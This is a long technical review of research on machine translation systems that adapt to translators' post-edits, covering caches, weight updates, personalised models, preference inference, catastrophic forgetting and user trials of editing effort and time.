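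Another 24 professionals took part in the main experiment, split into four groups with three people per language in each. One group saw no highlights. The other three each saw a different kind: passages that the first translators had agreed on, errors predicted by a program trained to find them, or words for which the translation model's uncertainty was high. Agreement on edited characters averaged 73% across the groups, which Sarti and colleagues take as a sign that people edited in broadly similar ways.

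But some translators edited much more than others. The three Dutch translators who worked without highlights changed 7%, 18% and 32% of the characters in the same social media posts. In the abstracts they changed 2%, 10% and 19%, in the same order, which suggests that each translator has their own threshold for making a change. A system trained on the first translator's edits would learn that its drafts were nearly finished, while one trained on the third's would learn that the same drafts were poor.

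The amount of editing also differed by language. Without highlights, the Dutch translators changed 14% of the text on average and the Italians only 5%. The Italian groups with highlights changed 12% to 16%, depending on the type of highlight, while the Dutch groups with highlights changed 9% to 11%. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part, but each group had only three people, so individual habits could account for some of the difference. Most translators said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing, which is hard to reconcile with the Italian figures. A system that directs users to particular words, as some interactive systems do, will probably influence the edits it receives.

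Sarti and colleagues built a statistical model to predict how long each segment in this experiment would take to edit. The model accounted for 93% of the variation in editing time (R² = 0.93) when its inputs included the translator and the segment. Without that information, it used general features such as text length, language, subject area and highlights, and accounted for 41%. So more than half of the variation depended on the particular translator and segment. This doesn't show that translators disagreed about what to change, because the model measures only time, and the figure combines the effect of slow translators with that of segments that slow everyone down.

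Sarti and colleagues also measured how many errors the translators missed by planting 13 serious ones before the experiment, such as a swapped number or a missing "no" that reversed the meaning of "no significant differences". Translators without highlights edited 44% of the planted errors, and those with highlights edited 60% to 63%. Only three of the six translators without highlights edited the passage with the missing "no", and all six left the same three errors unedited, each of them a wrong acronym.

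Even so, post-editing usually improved the text. Other professionals marked the errors in a sample of 148 segments. The raw Italian translation had 55 major and 95 minor errors, while the versions edited without highlights averaged 19 major and 79 minor ones. For Dutch, the counts fell from 39 major and 95 minor errors to 24 and 77. The Dutch group that saw the trained program's highlights did worst. Its texts had fewer major errors (30) than the raw translation but more minor ones (104), mainly because minor readability problems rose from 27 to 41. Readability is partly a matter of taste, so the reviewers may have been marking wording that the translators considered an improvement.

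### What a system should learn from a disagreement

When two translators edit the same translation differently, one of them may be wrong, or they may have different tastes, clients or readings of an ambiguous source.

In Koponen and Salmi's study, the machine translated "unless you ask us not to", from a BBC page, into Finnish that meant "except if you ask us to be". All five students corrected this, each in a different way. Translated back into English, four of their versions were "ask us not to publish", "ask that we not use it", "forbid it" and "specifically forbid it". The fifth was ungrammatical. A system can safely learn that the draft was bad and treat the four grammatical versions as acceptable answers. It should learn nothing from the ungrammatical one, and it should not rank any of the other four lower because another student chose different words.

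A correct fix for an error is useful to everyone and belongs in the shared model once someone has checked it. Agreement between translators is evidence that they are right, but not proof. Six professionals all left the same wrong acronyms in place, and a system that treated unedited text as correct would have learned to repeat them.

Edits that reflect *taste* should affect only the translator who made them. If a Finnish translator always deletes optional pronouns, a personal update can save that translator some work, but a shared update would impose the habit on people who prefer to keep the pronouns. A single deletion is weak evidence even for a personal update.

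*Client style*, such as "casing" in the pump manual, belongs in the client's translation memory or glossary. An edit is more likely to reflect client style when several translators make the same change for one client and not for others. If the client's glossary already contains the term, the system doesn't need to infer it from edits.

The system should be more cautious about learning from edits when the source is *ambiguous*. English "you" can address one person or several, but Finnish has separate forms, and the plural is also the polite form. The BBC page gives little reason to prefer one, and the machine's draft mixed them. If one translator chooses the singular and another the plural, a method that must label one of them better will learn a preference that the source does not support. The system should treat both as possible and look for context, or ask. Once the BBC decides how to address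 its readers, the system can store that choice as client style.

### The case for learning from needless edits

A developer might object to calling these edits "needless". Koponen and Salmi judged whether the Finnish needed a change, but the user may have wanted one anyway. If someone takes the trouble to rewrite a correct sentence, a system that produces the preferred wording next time will save them from doing it again. This is clearly true for client terminology such as "casing".

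The argument is weaker for personal taste, partly because people don't always stand by their own changes. Koponen and Salmi mention a study by Flanagan and Christensen in which three trainee translators, looking back on their post-editing, said they had spent a lot of time on unnecessary changes of style. A system that learned those preferences would reproduce choices the trainees themselves regretted. Edits also vary with the instructions and with what the screen highlights, so an edit may reflect those conditions as much as a lasting preference.

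Unnecessary edits are also riskier to copy. In Koponen and Salmi's data, 13% of the unnecessary edits left an error in the text, compared with 5% of the necessary ones. An unnecessary edit can introduce a mistake, and if the system stores that edit as a preference, it will repeat the mistake in later translations.

None of these experiments tested whether a translator makes the same optional change again in a later text, which would distinguish a preference from a passing choice. A deployed system can track whether changes recur. If the translator of the pump manual changes "housing" to "casing" for this manufacturer but keeps "housing" for the next, the preference is probably the client's. If the translator makes the change in every job, the preference is probably the translator's own, and the system should not apply it to other people's drafts.

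## Experiments with simulated users: learning, over-generalising and forgetting

Most experiments on learning from corrections use a *simulated user*, because a fair comparison of ten methods would otherwise require one translator to edit the same manual ten times, each time as if it were new. In translation, the simulated corrections usually come from a reference, which is an existing human translation of the text. The system translates a sentence, receives the reference as if it were a translator's post-edit, and learns from it before starting the next sentence. *Online Learning for Effort Reduction in Interactive Neural Machine Translation* (Peris and Casacuberta, 2018) tested 56 combinations of training algorithm and learning rate on each of ten translation tasks, which would have been impractical with human translators.

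Peris and Casacuberta acknowledge that only real users can show how much effort a system saves. The biggest difference is that simulations use reference translations in place of post-edits. The translator of the pump sentence kept "technicians must" because it was already there. Someone translating from scratch might have written "Disconnect the pump from the mains before removing the casing", and a simulation would count most of the machine's sentence as wrong. This exaggerates the amount of editing and teaches the system to rephrase acceptable sentences.

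In other ways the simulated user is too good. Unlike real translators, it never overlooks an error or stops halfway. It also can't respond to improvements in an adaptive system's drafts. A translator may decide to leave more of a better draft alone, but the reference stays the same.

### Caches and re-ranking

The older *phrase-based* systems built a translation from a table of phrase pairs and separately scored how natural the result was in the target language. In *Online adaptation to post-edits for phrase-based statistical machine translation*, Bertoldi, Simianer and colleagues (2014) left the large model of such a system unchanged and added a small local model that starts empty with each document and grows with each approved sentence.

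One of their documents contains the heading "Annex to the Technical Offer". The system translated it into Italian as "Allegato a Technical offerta", and the approved version was "Allegato all' Offerta Tecnica". The program first matches the phrases already in the system, pairing "Annex" with "Allegato" and "to the" with "all'". This leaves one unmatched phrase on each side, so the program pairs "Technical Offer" with "Offerta Tecnica". It stores the new pair, the existing pair for "Annex" and the whole sentence in a cache. It throws away the pair for "to the" because storing pairs made up only of function words lowered the quality of later translations. When "Technical Offer" comes up again 33 sentences later, the cache supplies the right translation.

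If the cache holds several translations of a phrase, one version of the method scores them by frequency. For example, if "Offerta Tecnica" was used three times and "Proposta Tecnica" once, the first scores 0.75 and the second 0.25. Another version scores each entry by how recently it entered the cache. A second cache stores sequences of up to four words from the approved text, and translations that reuse them score higher.

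Bertoldi and colleagues also tried forcing the system to use whatever the cache contained, but this was too strict. Some cached pairs were wrong, and others fitted only the sentence they came from, such as the singular "service" paired with the plural "servizi". They instead let the cached phrases compete with the system's own, a simple defence against over-generalisation because the large model could reject unlikely phrases.

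*Re-ranking* works on finished translations. The system lists its 200 best candidates for a sentence, and a separate program chooses among them. The program describes each candidate by the phrase pairs and word sequences it contains, f(x, y), and has a weight w for each of these features. If its choice ŷ differs from the approved translation y, it updates the weights:

w ← w + f(x, y) − f(x, ŷ)

Features that the two translations share cancel out. The rest gain weight if they come from the approved version and lose weight if they come from the rejected one. In this way the program learned to prefer "ed IBM" to "e IBM", since the Italian word for "and", "e", often becomes "ed" before a vowel.

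The re-ranker gives more weight to longer matches, which raised BLEU but didn't always reduce editing. For "Restore the backup file upon Customer request", it picked a candidate with the word "file" misplaced at the end, because that candidate shared a four-word sequence with the reference. The original choice would have taken fewer edits to fix. Excluding one text on which little worked, re-ranking raised BLEU in 41 of 42 comparisons on technical documents, but in 10 of the 42 it also raised the number of edits needed to reach the reference.

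With both caches and re-ranking, the gains were between 1 and 10 BLEU points on 25 of the 33 test sets. Bertoldi and colleagues left the other eight out of that range because the method brought no reliable improvement on them. Those eight are versions of two texts, part of a software manual and a European Parliament motion, each post-edited by four translators in a field test using a system that did not adapt. Of the three texts for which the experiment had post-edits from several people, the method worked well on only one, another part of the manual that had gone through the same kind of field test.

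The likely reason is repetition, since a cached translation of a phrase like "Technical Offer" helps only if the phrase appears again. Bertoldi and colleagues measure repetition by the share of distinct words and short word sequences that occur more than once within a window of 1,000 words. On the technical documents, this rate accounted for about 80% of the variation in how much the phrase caches helped.

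### Changing the weights after every sentence

A neural system has no phrase table to add to, so a correction has to change the weights or go into the context. Turchi, Negri and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Learning from Human Post-Edits for Neural Machine Translation*, updated the weights step by step as post-edits arrived, and found significant improvements over unchanging models in two language pairs. The basic update is a single step of ordinary training on a single sentence:

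θ ← θ − ρ · ∇ℓ(x, y′)

θ stands for all the weights, and ℓ(x, y′) is the model's loss on the corrected sentence y′, which is high when the model gives that sentence a low probability. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the system moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate ρ sets the size of the step.

Peris and Casacuberta tested such updates on five kinds of text, each translated from English into German and French. The table gives English-to-German BLEU scores for the two extremes, Xerox printer manuals and the Bulletin of the European Union.

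| What the system had trained on | Printer manuals, without → with updates | EU bulletin, without → with updates |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament text only | 6.6 → 20.4 | 18.1 → 20.8 |
| The same kind of text only | 24.4 → 28.9 | 35.8 → 36.1 |
| Both | 27.3 → 33.6 | 37.1 → 36.8 |

The printer manuals are highly repetitive, and much of what they repeat was missing from the training data. The bulletin contained almost no phrases that were both repeated and new to a system trained on earlier issues, so the updates did not help. Part of the large gain in the first row may have little to do with terminology. A system trained only on parliamentary speeches produced far too many words for short instructions such as "press select to save the setting", and it could have improved a lot just by producing shorter output.

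The learning rate was critical. Two popular training algorithms, Adam and Adagrad, would "completely distort the model" unless the rate was very low, and even then they did worse than the alternatives. For the German bulletin, the best rate in the search was 0.00001, which meant learning almost nothing from the text. This was a thousandth of the best rate for French TED talks with the same algorithm.

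### A small set of weights for each user

Wuebker, Simianer and DeNero (2018), in *Compact Personalized Models for Neural Machine Translation*, describe how the translation company Lilt could make personal updates affordable. All users share one set of base weights, and the service stores only each user's differences from it:

W = W_base + W_user

A penalty during training pushes whole blocks of W_user to exactly zero, so the service doesn't have to store them. This shrinks a user's file to about a quarter of the full model, or 9.2 million numbers instead of 36.2 million. The size matters because the system has to load a user's weights quickly and finish each update within a few hundred milliseconds to keep up with the translator.

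For each corrected sentence, the system takes up to three training steps, stopping early if the model gives the sentence a high enough probability. Wuebker and colleagues compared these updates with training in advance on translations the user already had. On one user's financial documents, the unadapted system scored 35.7 BLEU. Training in advance raised this to 47.5, sentence-by-sentence updates to 48.2, and the two together to 50.6. The compact version scored 51.3.

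On another user's technical support texts, training in advance raised the score from 32.7 to 44.2, but adding sentence-by-sentence updates lowered it to 41.8. The test sentences were a random sample from a translation memory, so they were mostly unrelated, and what the system learned from one was often wrong for another. With one choice of which weights to adapt, sentence-by-sentence updates alone produced a score of 30.9, below the 32.7 the system scored without any adaptation. A developer could avoid some of this damage by measuring how repetitive a job is before turning the updates on.

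### Teaching a new word

Translators most resent having to repeat corrections to names and technical terms. Kothur, Knowles and Koehn (2018), in *Document-Level Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested how quickly a neural system learns these corrections. Such a system splits an unfamiliar word into pieces from its vocabulary and may put them back together incorrectly. In an English–German test, the system changed the name of the drug Siklos to "Xenlos" when translating a leaflet about it.

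Updating the model after each sentence raised the share of new words translated correctly in 47 medical documents only from 40% to 62%. Many drug names had to appear ten or more times before the model copied them correctly, and it never learned some of them. A translator using this system would have to correct "Xenlos" repeatedly, since each correction would make only a small difference. An average over a whole document hides this, so *Non-Parametric Online Learning from Human Feedback for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) scores words separately by how often they have already appeared in corrected sentences.

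Kothur and colleagues got better results by training the system on a short list of new words and their translations before it started the document. In practice, the translator would supply one translation for each word, but in the experiment a program extracted the list from the reference translation. Accuracy on new words rose to 88%, and adding sentence-by-sentence updates raised it to 89%. BLEU rose from 51.1 to 53.8. On news stories, the two methods together raised accuracy on new words from 49% to 72%.

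They also tried forcing the model to use the listed translation wherever the word appeared, instead of adapting the model. Accuracy on new words was about as high as with adaptation on the medical texts and higher on the news, but BLEU fell slightly below that of the unadapted system without forced translations. The model sometimes repeated a drug name more often than necessary or joined it to fragments of other words. Forcing translations had caused similar problems in a phrase-based system.

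The word list also led to over-generalisation on a small scale. German words change their endings with their role in the sentence, but the list gave only one form of each. After training, the model used fewer forms of the new words than the human translators had, repeating the listed form where another ending might have been right. Niehues (2021) described a similar problem in *Continuous Learning in Neural Machine Translation using Bilingual Dictionaries*. The best methods raised the share of new and rare words translated correctly from 30% to as much as 70%, but the system chose the right dictionary word more than 90% of the time. Many of the remaining errors must therefore have been the right word in the wrong form.

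### Finishing the translator's sentence

An interactive system uses a correction at once, before any training. In the version that Peris and Casacuberta built, the user fixes the first mistake in the sentence, and the system treats everything before it as approved. If the approved part is the words y₁ to yₖ, the system looks for the most probable ending:

choose yₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₂, … to maximise p(yₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₂, … | x, y₁, …, yₖ)

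This suits neural models well because they generate text from left to right, basing each word on the source and the words before it. The program makes the model start with the approved words and then continue as usual.

The user can type just the first few letters of a word. If they type "int", the program gives every word that doesn't begin with those letters a probability of zero. This rules out "entire" and "whole" but leaves words like "integer" and "intention", and the model picks the most likely remaining word. In the pump sentence, replacing the *h* of "housing" with a *c* might be enough to get "casing", but it might also produce "cover".

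The simulated user compares the draft with the reference, types the first character that differs, gets a new ending and repeats this until the two match. Peris and Casacuberta count the keystrokes and mouse actions per character of the reference. For European Parliament text in German, the best earlier phrase-based system needed 49 actions per 100 characters, and the neural one needed 32. Updating the weights after every sentence reduced the count by about 4 or 5 actions per 100 characters on the printer manuals and hardly at all on the EU bulletin.

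This measure does not count reading time. Every keystroke can change the rest of the sentence, and a person has to read the new ending before deciding what to type next. A system that rewrites ten words after every keystroke could save typing and still be slower to use. The simulated user also rejects good synonyms that a person might accept.

Lam, Kreutzer and Riezler (2018), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation*, reduced typing by having a simulated user only judge how good a partial translation is. The system requests a judgment only when its next-word prediction is uncertain, about five times per sentence on average.

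### A second model that corrects the first

Companies often buy translations from a system whose weights they can't change. They can still train a second model to correct its output, an approach called *automatic post-editing*. The second model receives the source sentence and the machine translation and writes an improved version. Each of its training examples also includes a corrected translation.

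*Online Neural Automatic Post-editing for Neural Machine Translation* (Negri, Turchi and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 5,472 sentences from an information technology project, translated from English into Italian. The experiment used four translation systems of increasing quality. The "specialised" ones had trained on 416,000 earlier sentences from the same project, and the "adaptive" ones learned from each new correction. A *generic corrector* had trained on 6.6 million varied artificial examples. An *adaptive corrector* started out the same, but before each sentence it trained briefly on the most similar earlier correction, if it was similar enough, and afterwards it trained on the new one. Reference translations again took the place of a translator's corrections. The table gives BLEU scores.

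| Translation system | Uncorrected | With generic corrector | With adaptive corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 40.3 | 39.0 | 47.1 |
| Generic, adaptive | 45.6 | 41.9 | 48.1 |
| Specialised | 52.1 | 45.5 | 53.5 |
| Specialised, adaptive | 55.0 | 47.4 | 54.8 |

The generic corrector made every system worse, and the best system lost the most. The corrector had less information about the project than the specialised systems did, so its changes to their terminology were more likely to replace a right word with a wrong one. It had also been trained on drafts from other systems, some of them much weaker. Because those drafts usually needed work, it was likely to change good drafts too.

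Negri and colleagues attribute the falling scores to the lack of project data, but they did not count how often the corrector changed text that was already acceptable. The scores are therefore only indirect evidence of over-correction. Some changes may have been harmless rewordings, which also lower BLEU when they move the text away from the reference.

The adaptive corrector raised the generic system's score by 6.8 points but did not help the best system, whose score fell by 0.2, within the margin of error. A company that uses a corrector should therefore test it again whenever the translation system improves, because it may make the improved system's drafts worse. A corrector can also learn from its mistakes. The phrase-based corrector of Chatterjee, Gebremelak and colleagues reduces the weight of a correction rule when the human translator changes what the rule produced.

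### Describing the user's taste

A system that uses a language model can learn from edits without training the model. Gao and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, including CIPHER, which turns each edit into a short written description of the user's preference. They use the name PRELUDE for the general setting, in which a system infers preferences from edits and tries to keep total editing low. Over 200 rounds, GPT-4 wrote summaries or emails, and a second copy of GPT-4 played the user. The simulated user's preferences depended on the kind of document. For example, news summaries had to suit young children, and summaries of Wikipedia pages had to use bullet points. The writing model was not told which kind of document it had.

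When the researchers asked GPT-4, acting as the simulated user, to edit a text to match a preference, it always changed something, even if the text already matched. So they had to add a separate first step in which GPT-4 decided whether the text needed editing.

The table gives the total edit distance over the 200 rounds, in thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

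| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48.3 | 31.1 |
| One description for all documents, inferred once from the early rounds | 65.2 | 24.6 |
| One description for all documents, updated every round | 57.9 | 26.9 |
| Five similar past edits placed in the prompt | 38.6–39.7 | 30.9–32.4 |
| CIPHER, best version | 33.0 | 8.4 |
| The true preference | 6.6 | 1.9 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Putting past edits into the prompt helped with summaries but not with emails, and made the prompts much longer. Past edits might work better for a single client's pump manual than they did here, because they preserve exact terms such as "casing", which a description of someone's preferences could easily omit.

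The second and third rows clearly show over-generalisation. With a single description of the user's taste, the summaries needed 20% to 35% more editing than with no learning. The user wanted fairy-tale language for one kind of document and terse bullet points for another, so a description that suited one was bad for the rest. The preferences for emails were more alike, and a single description helped there.

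Even CIPHER mixed up the preferences. For summaries, its descriptions were closest to the right kind of document only 48% to 57% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. For summaries of research papers, the user wanted something like a tweet, with emojis. The inferred description listed bullet points and emojis in round 20, and still listed bullet points in rounds 111 and 193. The method may have helped preserve the mistake, because it keeps any description that led to little editing, even if the description contains errors.

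The writer and the simulated user were the same model, so the writer may also have been unusually good at interpreting the user's preferences. Gao and colleagues ran a small check with three people, whom they told what to prefer. The people left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. Because the preferences were assigned, this doesn't show how well the method would infer people's own.

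### What the model loses

Training on a narrow set of examples can erase abilities that a model had before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The update rule shows why. A step on a new sentence uses only that sentence's gradient, but it moves weights that every other sentence also uses. For a small step, the change in the model's loss on an old sentence is approximately

−ρ · (∇ℓ_old · ∇ℓ_new)

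If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the correction also improves the old sentence, but if they point in opposite directions, the old sentence gets worse. The rule includes no check for which case applies.

A constructed example shows how this affects the word *Netz*. Suppose a very small model chooses between "mains" and "net" by adding two numbers, one used in all texts and one that depends on the subject. The function σ turns the sum into the probability of "mains". At the start that probability is 12% in every text, which is fine for fishing brochures. A translator then corrects "net" to "mains" in three electrical sentences. Each correction raises the number for electrical texts, as it should, but also raises the general number by the same amount. The last row of the table shows a remedy called *replay*, in which the model also trains on one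 old fishing sentence after each correction.

| After three corrections | "mains" in electrical texts | "mains" in fishing texts |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 12% | 12% |
| Learning rate 1 | 81% | 43% |
| Learning rate 0.5 | 56% | 29% |
| Learning rate 1, with replay | 73% | 16% |

Without replay, the model now gets *Netz* wrong in 43% of fishing sentences, although no one corrected any of them. Halving the learning rate reduces these errors only because the model has learned less. If the translator keeps making corrections until the model reaches 81% on electrical texts, the error rate on fishing texts will be back at 43%. Replay slows the learning a little and prevents most of the damage. In a real network, a high learning rate does additional harm. When Kothur and colleagues set it too high, or trained on the word list for too long, their model produced loops of repeated words.

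Replaying one old sentence for every correction doubles the training, and an update that has to finish within a few hundred milliseconds leaves little time for that. The developer also needs access to suitable old data. In the example, replay worked because the old sentence contained *Netz*, and a randomly chosen sentence probably would not have.

To detect forgetting, a developer has to test the updated model on the tasks it could already do. *Towards Continual Learning for Multilingual Machine Translation via Vocabulary Substitution* (2021) does this for models that learn a new language, by scoring the original languages again after the update. Its criteria for a good update are speed, strong performance on the new language and little loss on the old ones. The translation experiments with simulated users scored each system only on the text it was adapting to. If a system had gained 10 points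 on a printer manual but become much worse at translating other text, the published figures would not have shown the loss.

Jeong and colleagues found more direct evidence of loss in their work on hospital summaries, where models became less accurate after a single round of training on edits. An assistant that learns every day could go through hundreds of rounds, each starting with the errors left by the last.

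Several of the translation systems avoid long-term drift by discarding what they learn. Bertoldi and colleagues empty the caches after each document, and Kothur and colleagues restore the original weights. This limits any damage to one document, but the system starts the next one prone to its old mistakes. Kothur and colleagues suggest that resetting may be unnecessary when the documents are very similar. Wuebker and colleagues' design keeps what it learns from a user's corrections without affecting other users, because the base weights never change. That user's own W_user can still drift, although the penalty on it reduces this risk somewhat by discouraging large departures from the base model.

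Experiments with simulated users are also unlikely to reveal whether a system is drifting towards agreeing with the user. They use the same reference to represent what the user wants and to measure accuracy, so a system that learns to please the user will always appear to be improving.

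## Trials with translators: does an adaptive system save work?

Unlike simulations, trials with translators can show how long corrections take and how good the finished text is. Most trials compare a *static* system, which never changes, with an adaptive one that starts out identical and learns from each corrected sentence.

In *On the Evaluation of Adaptive Machine Translation for Human Post-Editing* (Bentivogli, Bertoldi and colleagues, 2016), 16 professionals post-edited machine translations of legal and information technology texts from English into Italian or French. Adaptation reduced HTER by up to 10.6%. Each translator edited the same document with and without adaptation, so differences between people or texts can't explain the result. However, translators may remember their solutions when they edit a document the second time.

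*A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017) avoided this by giving the two versions of each document to different people. Over five days, 29 translation students at Heidelberg post-edited patent titles and abstracts translated from English into German. Both systems translated the same 2,209 sentences. HTER was 35.5% with the static system and about 5 points lower with the adaptive one. The students used 73 keystrokes and mouse clicks per sentence with the static system and 12 fewer with the adaptive one.

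The students could use dictionaries and Wikipedia but not translation memories, because the official translations of the patents are online and the students might have copied them. In ordinary work, a translation memory would already supply some of the repeated phrases that the adaptive system learned, so the system's advantage might be smaller.

*Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues, 2019) reports a test with three professionals in the commercial software they used every day. The texts were two 150-sentence descriptions of medical equipment, translated from English into Spanish. *A User Study of the Incremental Learning in NMT* (Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues, 2020) adds three more translators. Across all six, adaptation lowered HTER from 39.5% to 32.8% on the first document and from 36.2% to 34.3% on the second.

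Many of the gains came from names and technical terms. One sentence mentioned "end tidal CO2", the carbon dioxide at the end of a breath. The static system translated "tidal" as *maremoto*, which means tsunami, while an adapted system used the correct term.

### Time saved

The evidence that adaptation saves time is much weaker. In Heidelberg, students using the adaptive system were 3.7% faster per character, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% range runs from 10% faster to 3% slower, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful saving. Practice mattered much more, with students needing 29% less time per character on the fifth day than on the first. According to Karimova and colleagues, the trial by Bentivogli and colleagues also found no significant time saving.

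Domingo and colleagues reported significant time savings for four of their six translators. The table gives the average number of seconds each translator spent on a sentence.

| Translator's experience | Static system | Adaptive system | System used first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 37.9 | 33.0 | Static |
| 5 years | 38.0 | 27.0 | Static |
| 1 year | 80.2 | 46.7 | Static |
| 5 years | 30.5 | 30.4 | Adaptive |
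| 1 month | 37.5 | 47.4 | Adaptive |
| 22 years | 53.7 | 49.7 | Adaptive |

The three largest savings all went to people who used the adaptive system second. Domingo and colleagues suggest that the translator with one month's experience was slower with the adaptive system because she used it first, before she was comfortable with the task. But if practice explains her result, it probably also explains part of the savings in the first three rows.

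Everyone also edited the same document first, so practice can't be separated from the difficulty of the texts. A recalculation from the table suggests that adaptation saved about 7 seconds per sentence, while working on the second document saved about 9. Much of the saving from adaptation depends on the translator who went from 80.2 seconds to 46.7. Without that person, it falls to about 3 seconds. (The times seem to allow for the second document's longer sentences, since they are about a third lower than the 2019 paper's figures for the same sessions.)

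### Why fewer edits can take just as long

Adaptation mostly saves technical effort, the term *Time Is Effort* (2025) uses for edits and keystrokes. An adaptive system can spare the translator of the pump manual from retyping "casing" on every later page, but the translator has already done the slow part, finding out what the client wanted. The translator also still has to check each sentence for errors.

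Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, recorded how differently translators work. Nine professionals post-edited news from English into Spanish, using drafts from nine systems of varying quality. The slowest translator took 6.4 seconds per word despite making relatively few changes (an HTER of 39%). This person left the editing window more than 100 times per text, probably to look things up. Another had an HTER of 50% but took only 3.0 seconds per word. A third had almost the same HTER as the second but took 6.3 seconds per word, rewriting passages repeatedly and making more than twice as many insertions and deletions.

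Karimova and colleagues defend edit counts as a measure of effort. They found that sentences with a higher HTER also took longer to edit, and they argue that edit counts are more reliable than time because time varies so much between people. But a difficult sentence needs both more changes and more thought, so the correlation doesn't show how much time a translator saves when the system removes the easy changes. Karimova and colleagues also caution that the link may not be directly causal.

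Fewer edits don't guarantee a better text either. In the Spanish trial, the two translators with the lowest HTER were among the three with the highest proportions of substandard sentences, although the differences between translators were not statistically significant. Better drafts did seem to help. About a quarter of the final sentences fell below the required standard when translators worked from the weakest system's drafts, compared with 11% for the system with the highest BLEU score.

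### Interactive systems

Interactive systems could save more typing, and the early trials tested them without letting them learn from one sentence to the next.

For *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation* (2014), Green, Wang and colleagues recruited 16 professional translators for French to English and 16 for English to German. Each translated about 3,000 words of software, medical and news text, partly by post-editing and partly with interactive suggestions. They were slower with interactive suggestions, averaging 54.6 seconds per sentence for French to English, compared with 46.0 when post-editing, and 63.3 seconds for English to German, compared with 51.8.

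The extra time may have improved the English translations. Professional judges ranked the results, and an interactive translation had about a 53% chance of beating a post-edited one. For German there was no significant difference. Translators who changed more tended to produce worse texts from French to English, where the drafts were good, but heavier editing improved the result from English to German, where the drafts were poor.

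CasMaCat, a European research project, compared interactive translation prediction with conventional post-editing at a translation agency in Madrid. In its 2013 trial, nine translators with an average of 23 years' experience worked from English into Spanish. All of them already knew post-editing, but the interactive mode was new to them. *Interactive Translation Prediction vs. Conventional Post-editing in Practice* (Sanchis-Trilles, Alabau and colleagues, 2014) reports that the interactive mode could be as fast as post-editing even with little training, and that it took fewer keystrokes. Many of the translators said afterwards that with more practice they could have been just as fast in the interactive mode as in post-editing. The translators had instructions to keep as much of the machine translation as possible and make no stylistic changes, so they probably typed less than they would have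 in other work.

The following year, five professional translators alternated between interactive and ordinary post-editing for six weeks. Alabau, Carl and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Advanced Post-editing*, found that the interactive mode was about 5% slower overall, and only one translator was faster with it. The translators deleted less text in this mode but typed more, so they made nearly the same number of manual changes. They improved at it with practice, mainly by learning to check the suggestions before typing over them, while their speed at ordinary post-editing did not change.

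Alabau and colleagues projected that the interactive mode would overtake post-editing between the sixth and seventh weeks. The projection covers only typing time and leaves out the first and last weeks, when the translators worked at the agency with eye-tracking equipment. In the sixth week the translators got slower again, perhaps because of the equipment, network delays and a harder text. So the study shows that people can learn to use an interactive system, but not that they end up faster with it.

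Translators' opinions were mixed too. Some in the six-week study complained that when they returned to a sentence, the original machine translation had often replaced their corrected version. After an earlier round of feedback, the project had added a search-and-replace function that also applied to future suggestions. A translator could replace "housing" with "casing" once and never see "housing" suggested again. Such explicit rules give translators some of the benefits of an adaptive system.

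### Better drafts or more tolerant translators

A lower HTER could also mean that translators have got used to the system's wording. Someone who has seen "separate the pump" all morning may stop changing it to "disconnect". HTER then falls, although the drafts are no better. In the 2019 trial by Domingo and colleagues, even the static system's drafts got closer to the final texts as people worked through the first document. The text may have become easier, or the translators may have become more comfortable with the system's style.

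Adaptive systems add a related problem. If a translator uses a wrong term and the system repeats it, the translator will probably leave it alone, and HTER counts the repeated mistake as a success. Even a single draft can influence the translator's choice of words, a finding that Green and colleagues credit to their earlier controlled experiment, *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013).

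HTER can't detect any of this because it compares the draft with the same translator's final text. A fairer check uses translations written without the system or judges who did not do the editing.

Bentivogli and colleagues ran the second kind of check. Their evaluators judged the adaptive system's drafts to be significantly better than the static system's, and found no significant difference between the final texts. This is good evidence that adaptation improved the drafts without harming the final texts.

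Karimova and colleagues scored the machine's drafts against both the students' post-edits and the official patent translations. The adaptive system's error rate was 5 points lower than the static system's when measured against the post-edits (HTER), but only about 1 point lower when measured against the official translations. A patent about an "image recorder" shows one reason for the gap. The official translation used *Bildaufnehmer*, but a student chose *Bildaufnahmeapparat*. The adaptive system learned the student's word, which lowered HTER but brought the text no closer to the official version.

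Still, a 1-point gain is sizable compared with the effect of the students' own corrections, which brought the static system's drafts only about 1.4 points closer to the official translations. Corrections add so few points because there are many good ways to translate a patent. The final texts produced with the adaptive system were also slightly closer to the official translations, but the difference was not significant.

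Two outside translators, who didn't know which system had produced the drafts, checked 600 post-edits from the trial with six professionals. They found the results similar overall, but gave somewhat more top scores for accuracy when the translator had used the adaptive system. But they saw only the first 50 sentences of each document. In the 2019 trial, the effect on the second document became noticeable only from about the 30th sentence, which means the system had learned very little when it drafted much of the text they read.

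An independent reference can also make a useful change look like a mistake. After their interactive trial, Green and colleagues retrained the system on the translators' corrections and tested it on later sentences. HTER fell by almost 2 points in both language pairs, but BLEU against independent references rose by 1.0 point for French to English and fell by 1.4 for English to German. In one French sentence, most of the translators rendered *ligne de chimiothérapie* with the medical term "line of chemotherapy". The retrained system did too, but the reference had "previous chemotherapy treatment", so the new translation scored worse than the old one. In a case like this, human judges are more useful than a single reference.

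### Did the simulations predict the results?

Before their trial, Domingo and colleagues tested the same two documents with a simulated user. The table gives the percentage of editing needed with the static and the adaptive system. The simulated row measures the distance to a reference translation, and the other rows measure the distance to the translators' own post-edits.

| | First document, static → adaptive | Second document, static → adaptive |
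|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | 54.0 → 48.5 | 56.1 → 55.0 |
| First three translators | 39.5 → 34.2 | 38.4 → 34.2 |
| All six translators | 39.5 → 32.8 | 36.2 → 34.3 |

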